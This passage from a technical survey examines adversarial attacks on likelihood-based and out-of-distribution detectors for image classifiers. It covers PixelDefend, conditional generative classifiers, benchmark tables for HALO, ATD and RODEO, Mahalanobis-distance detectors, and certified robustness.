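Averaging many such gradient estimates gives a usable direction even when the true gradient vanishes. Uesato and colleagues used this attack to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to 10%. Their starting accuracy is well above the 46% that Song and colleagues reported for an ordinary ResNet, and their implementation differs in that it purifies images by gradient descent on a smoother version of the likelihood. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports a separate attack that reduced accuracy to 9% at almost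 the same perturbation budget. It also reports that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust.

Uesato and colleagues define a model's *obscurity* to an attack as the gap between the model's true error under attack and the error that this particular attack reveals. PixelDefend's obscurity was at least 65 percentage points. By contrast, an adversarially trained classifier had 47% accuracy against PGD and 51% against SPSA, and for only 0.2% of images did SPSA succeed after PGD had failed. This agreement makes a large gap less likely, though it doesn't prove that the classifier's true accuracy under attack is 47%.

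Attacked images can be detected without a density model. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) fit a detector only to clean images, as they would a density model, but the detector uses the classifier's internal layers. They found that a perturbation's effect grew unusually fast between some pair of consecutive layers in 88% of attacked images and 4% of harmlessly transformed ones. An adaptive attacker would add this growth to the attack's objective, as it would add the likelihood against a likelihood-based detector, and the paper's tests include adaptive attacks.

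### Classifiers built from density models

A density model can also do the classifying. If it learns a separate density $p(x \mid y)$ for each class, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each label:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{j} p(x \mid j)\,p(j)}$$

The sum in the denominator is the density of the image, so the same model can reject improbable inputs. This might force an attacker to build an image that is probable under the wrong class, which should be difficult without changing what the image shows.

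Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, give a counterexample to any general guarantee. A version with numbers runs as follows, in a space of 3,072 dimensions:

- Class A has 0.1% of its examples inside a ball of radius 1 and the rest in a thin shell just outside it, up to radius 1.01.
- Class B has one example in a million inside the ball and the rest far away, between radii 2 and 3.
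- The model is exactly right about class B, but spreads class A evenly over everything up to radius 1.01.

In so many dimensions, the inner ball holds only about $5 \times 10^{-14}$ of the volume up to radius 1.01, so the model puts almost none of class A's probability mass there. The true odds that a point in the inner ball belongs to class A are 1,000 to 1, but the model gives odds of about 19 million to 1 that it belongs to class B.

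Almost half of all examples are class A points in the shell, which the model classifies correctly. An attacker can make the model confidently misclassify any of them by moving it inwards by at most 0.01. This move raises the model's density at the point by a factor of about 19 million, so a detector that rejects points with low likelihood will not reject it. Yet the model's mistake lowers the average log-likelihood of class A examples by only about 0.02 nats, which is far too little to notice in bits per dimension.

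The concentric-shell example shows that even a nearly perfect likelihood is not enough to rule out failure. Real images do not lie in concentric shells, so the example cannot show that practical models fail.

Training by likelihood also does little to make the model learn the classes. Knowing which of the ten labels applies shortens the encoding of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 3.3 bits, out of more than 10,000. Fetaya and colleagues trained a Glow model with one Gaussian per class in its latent space, and it classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adding a classification loss raised accuracy to 83.2% but worsened the likelihood from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per dimension.

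For the same reason, an image paired with the wrong label hardly has an unusual likelihood. A model can assign 99.999% probability to the right label if the image's log-likelihood is about 14 nats lower under each wrong one, but the log-likelihoods of ordinary images differ by far more than that.

They attacked two versions of the model with the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which uses gradients, and the boundary attack, which does not. To include the detector in the CW attack, they added a penalty that is positive only while the image's negative log-likelihood exceeds the detector's threshold. The boundary attack starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves towards the original while keeping that label. When the detector is included, every image along the way must also pass the detector.

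The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier without being detected, within an ℓ2 distance of 1.5 for digits and 33/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Attack | Aimed at the classifier only | Aimed at classifier and detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CW | 0% to 1% | 14% to 17% |
| MNIST | boundary | 36% to 43% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 0% | 3% to 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | boundary | 67% to 72% | 100% |

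The CIFAR-10 perturbation budget is small, about a thirteenth of the largest ℓ2 change that an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows. The detector's threshold was also strict, rejecting more than 21% of genuine test images. Someone who tried only the CW attack would have reported that the detector stops at least 94% of adaptive attacks.

Fetaya and colleagues conclude that they could train robust models for MNIST. Their table makes this doubtful, because a boundary attack that did not include the detector still got past it up to 43% of the time. The version adapted to include the detector scored 0% because it could not cross the improbable region between two digits to reach the adversarial images on the other side. Since including the detector can make an attack weaker, a careful test should run both versions and keep the stronger result for each image.

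The detector accepted every blend of 1,179 pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs, each pair drawn from two different classes. With digits, only 0.5% of pairs had all their intermediate images accepted. The CIFAR-10 blends were on average slightly more probable than the real photographs, perhaps because blending lowers contrast, which tends to raise the likelihood a flow assigns.

To find out why, they put MNIST digits on backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10. The digits stayed easy to classify, at 98% accuracy, but blends now looked as probable as real images. So the failure comes from the large amount of detail unrelated to the class, and better classification alone won't fix it.

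Diffusion models can classify in a similar way, by predicting the noise in an image under each label and choosing the label with the smallest average error. Robustness claims for these classifiers also need gradient-free tests, because the random noise and repeated network passes can cause PGD to miss weaknesses. A certificate that the label stays constant within some distance of an image does not guarantee that a likelihood detector will keep accepting the image when it is perturbed within that distance.

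### Attacks on accepted and rejected inputs

In OOD detection, the attacker may perturb the genuine images, the foreign ones, or both. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, define the attacks by the decision they reverse. For a detector that accepts an image when its score $S$ is at least $\tau$, their definitions become:

- ID→OOD: for a genuine image $x$ (ID stands for in-distribution), find $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ with $S(x+\delta) < \tau$.
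- OOD→ID: for a foreign image $x$, find $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ with $S(x+\delta) \ge \tau$.

When a detector scores inputs by likelihood, an ID→OOD attack perturbs an in-distribution input to lower its density, and an OOD→ID attack perturbs an out-of-distribution input to raise it. To measure AUROC under attack, researchers work without a fixed threshold and push each score as far as possible in the harmful direction, which is down for in-distribution inputs and up for out-of-distribution ones.

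The measured effect of an attack can depend heavily on whether it alters one or both of the groups of images that the detector separates. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on unaltered images, each group's scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and an attack can move any score by about 73% of the distance between the two group averages. Attacking either group alone lowers the AUROC to 0.67. Attacking both lowers it to 0.23, because the scores move toward each other and the averages swap order.

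The third figure, from the combined setting, is the worst for the detector, but it isn't always the relevant one. Someone trying to get an out-of-distribution image past a detector doesn't also perturb other people's in-distribution images. The combined setting describes an attacker who wants to make the detector useless, or several attackers with different aims.

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) tested existing detectors in all three settings. They ran PGD through the whole detector at 8/255, used CIFAR-10 as the genuine data, and averaged the results over eight foreign datasets. The detectors in the first three rows below all use a vision transformer (ViT) as the classifier but compute different scores. MSP is the probability of the most likely class. MD and RMD, two versions of the Mahalanobis distance, measure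 how far the classifier's internal features lie from those of genuine images.

| Detector | Unaltered | Genuine attacked | Foreign attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT with MSP | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| ViT with MD | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ViT with RMD | 0.951 | 0.427 | 0.446 | 0.025 |
| HAT with MD | 0.789 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.369 |
| ALOE with MSP | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
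| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

HAT is a form of adversarial training for classifiers, and ALOE trains a classifier on attacked genuine and foreign images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose ATD, which trains a second network on features from a HAT classifier to separate genuine images from foreign and generated ones. Every method except ATD falls below 0.5 when the attacker perturbs both genuine and foreign images.

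The first two rows also show that MD is much better than MSP when the attacker perturbs foreign images, but much worse when the attacker perturbs genuine ones. A paper that reported only one of these settings could recommend either score, depending on which one it reported.

The attack must target the detector as well as the classifier. OSAD, an earlier defence, had been tested with attacks on its classifier. Its detection AUROC was 0.813 under such an attack, but fell to 0.544 when the attack targeted the detection score. Testing OSAD only with attacks on its classifier is the same mistake as testing PixelDefend with attacks that ignore the purifier.

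### Newer robust detectors

HALO trains a classifier to make confident predictions on genuine images, to assign nearly equal probability to every class on foreign images, and to change its output as little as possible when either kind is attacked. It scores an image by how uncertain the classifier is. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared HALO with other methods on CIFAR-10 and six foreign datasets, using 40 steps of PGD at 8/255. The table shows their results averaged over the six foreign datasets. OE trains on foreign images without attacking them, ATOM attacks only the foreign training images, and TRADES is an adversarial training method for classification.

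| Detector | Unaltered | Genuine attacked | Foreign attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.967 | 0.095 | 0.646 | 0.005 |
| TRADES | 0.720 | 0.576 | 0.605 | 0.461 |
| ATD | 0.880 | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.489 |
| HALO | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |

ATOM would look moderately robust if one attacked only the foreign images, but an attacker who wants genuine images rejected defeats it almost completely.

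HALO performs best, but its scores depend heavily on which dataset supplies the out-of-distribution images. When the attacker perturbs both the CIFAR-10 images and the out-of-distribution images, HALO scores 0.489 against CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10. This is slightly worse than guessing. Handwritten digits are much easier to detect. With digits excluded, HALO averages 0.588 under the same attack and ATD averages 0.396, compared with the 0.693 ATD reached on the datasets chosen for its own paper.

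*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) also trains a classifier on attacked foreign images, but generates them from genuine ones. It adds noise to a genuine image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise while steering the result towards a related but different description. A screw might become a nail or a broken screw. The classifier learns these images as one extra class, and RODEO uses the score for that class to decide whether to reject an input. Performance under attack depends heavily on having close and varied examples. Averaged over six datasets, with each dataset's genuine images limited to one class at a time, the attacked AUROC was 0.656 with RODEO's images, 0.365 with ImageNet photographs and 0.071 with plain noise.

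With 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255 on both groups, the results for standard OOD detection were:

| Genuine images | Detector | Unaltered | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ATD | 0.943 | 0.691 |
| CIFAR-10 | RODEO | 0.932 | 0.695 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATD | 0.877 | 0.548 |
| CIFAR-100 | RODEO | 0.881 | 0.647 |

RODEO's advantage is clear on CIFAR-100 and negligible on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results are probably averages over several foreign datasets, as the paper's text describes, although the original table's caption suggests that CIFAR-100 was the only one. ATD's score of 0.691 nearly matches its earlier eight-dataset average and is about twice the 0.350 that Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured against CIFAR-100 alone. These results therefore don't show that RODEO withstands attacks with similar-looking photographs.

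RODEO's robustness also varies between tasks. With one class of house number as the genuine data, its AUROC falls from 0.786 to 0.338 under attack. On larger images, where the attack budget was only 2/255, its AUROC under attack was 0.735 on a set of ImageNet classes but 0.149 on MVTecAD, a collection of photographs for industrial inspection.

Li and colleagues train an encoder on attacked genuine images, using no foreign images, and score an input by its position among the resulting codes. They report that their AUROC exceeds ATD's by 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 on CIFAR-100, averaged over one unaltered condition and five attacks. However, an attacker would choose the attack that works best, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 in five conditions and 0 in the sixth would still average 0.75.

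A detector with an AUROC around 0.8 under attack can still accept most attacked foreign images. If the scores of genuine and foreign images were normally distributed with equal variance, HALO's AUROC of 0.796 under attack would mean that about 68% of attacked foreign images pass a threshold that accepts 95% of genuine ones. With its AUROC of 0.911 without an attack, about 40% of foreign images would pass. The actual rates depend on how the scores are distributed, so an operator should ask for those rates as well as the AUROC.

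### Which detectors use likelihood

These benchmarks say little about pixel likelihoods, because the detectors in their main comparisons score something else.

| Detector | What it scores |
|---|---|
| PixelCNN test, conditional Glow | density or probability of the pixels |
| MD | Gaussian density of a classifier's features |
| RMD | ratio of two Gaussian densities of the features |
| MSP, ALOE, HALO | the classifier's output probabilities |
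| ATD | output of a network trained to recognise foreign features |
| RODEO | the classifier's output for an extra "foreign" class |
| Sharpness-aware defence of Li and colleagues | position among an encoder's codes |

At a budget of 2/255, Glow's average score for attacked photographs is already far worse than its scores for house numbers or most other out-of-distribution photographs. Unless a few images account for most of that average, an ID→OOD attack at 8/255 would probably bring a plain likelihood detector's AUROC close to 0.

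### Likelihoods of learned representations

MD and RMD do give direct evidence about likelihoods computed on a classifier's features. MD fits a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ to the features of each class $k$, with one shared covariance $\Sigma$, and measures

$$\text{MD}_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$$

where $z$ stands for the features of the image. The log-density of a Gaussian is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\text{MD}_k(z)$ plus a constant, so rejecting images far from every class is the same as rejecting images with a low density under every class. This detector was the best of all on unaltered images, at 0.995, and the adaptive attack reduced it to 0.000 with both groups perturbed.

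RMD subtracts $\text{MD}_0$, the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the genuine data. Apart from constants, the result is a log-likelihood ratio between one class and the data as a whole. RMD resisted attacks on genuine images better than MD, scoring 0.427 to MD's 0.136, but still did worse than guessing in every attacked setting.

MD holds up better against attacks when its features come from an encoder trained to resist them (HAT). Its AUROC stays at 0.572 to 0.586 when the attacker perturbs one group, but reaches only 0.789 on unaltered images. That lower score on unaltered images may be partly due to the different network, since HAT did not use the vision transformer.

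Ding and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a diffusion model, and the tests described earlier used unaltered images. A better density model would not protect the encoder that feeds it. An attacker can use the latent attack on VAEs to push the representation of a foreign image towards that of any genuine image the detector accepts. If the two representations match, any score computed from them matches too, and a near match should be enough if the score varies smoothly. This attack also avoids differentiating through the numerical solver that computes the likelihood, whose long chain of steps might defeat PGD as PixelDefend's did. Tests of such a detector should include this attack, since a failed attack through the solver would be little evidence that the detector is robust.

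### Likelihood ratios and certificates

A pixel-level likelihood ratio, $p(x)/p_{\text{bg}}(x)$, gives the attacker a new option. Le Lan and Dinh prefer such ratios because they do not depend on the choice of coordinates, but that property has nothing to do with robustness. An attacker with a foreign image maximises

$$\log p(x+\delta) - \log p_{\text{bg}}(x+\delta)$$

and can do so either by raising the first density or by lowering the second. Flows make densities very easy to lower. If both models are flows and a perturbation makes the background density collapse more than the main one, the detector will accept the image without its having become any more probable under the main model. The ratio could resist this only if the two models reacted almost identically to every small perturbation. Training them with the same architecture might help, but RMD's results are a reason for caution.

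A certificate would settle the matter for a given image and budget. Certifying that a detector will reject a foreign image $x$ requires a proof that

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} S(x+\delta) < \tau$$

and certifying that it will accept a genuine one requires a proof that the minimum is at least $\tau$. No attack within the budget can break a valid proof, adaptive or not. An attacker can still step outside the budget, for example by shifting the image by one pixel.

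*Provably robust deep generative models* certifies a lower limit on a VAE's variational bound, which can protect genuine images from false rejection. It cannot show that a foreign image will stay below the threshold, because that requires an upper limit on the score. Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention certified OOD detection as a separate line of work. Results from that work are comparable with theirs only if the certificates cover the same groups of images at the same budget.

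Successful attacks also limit what any certificate could prove. Attacks with a budget of 2 levels raise Glow's average to 14 bits per dimension, so no valid certificate could guarantee a score below 14 for every test image at that budget. A threshold loose enough to accept all those attacked photographs would be of little use, because it would be looser than the 8 bits per dimension of a uniform model. A useful certificate for pixel likelihoods therefore needs a model whose density changes much more slowly than Glow's, but such a model may fit genuine images less well, as the Gaussian example of adversarial training showed.
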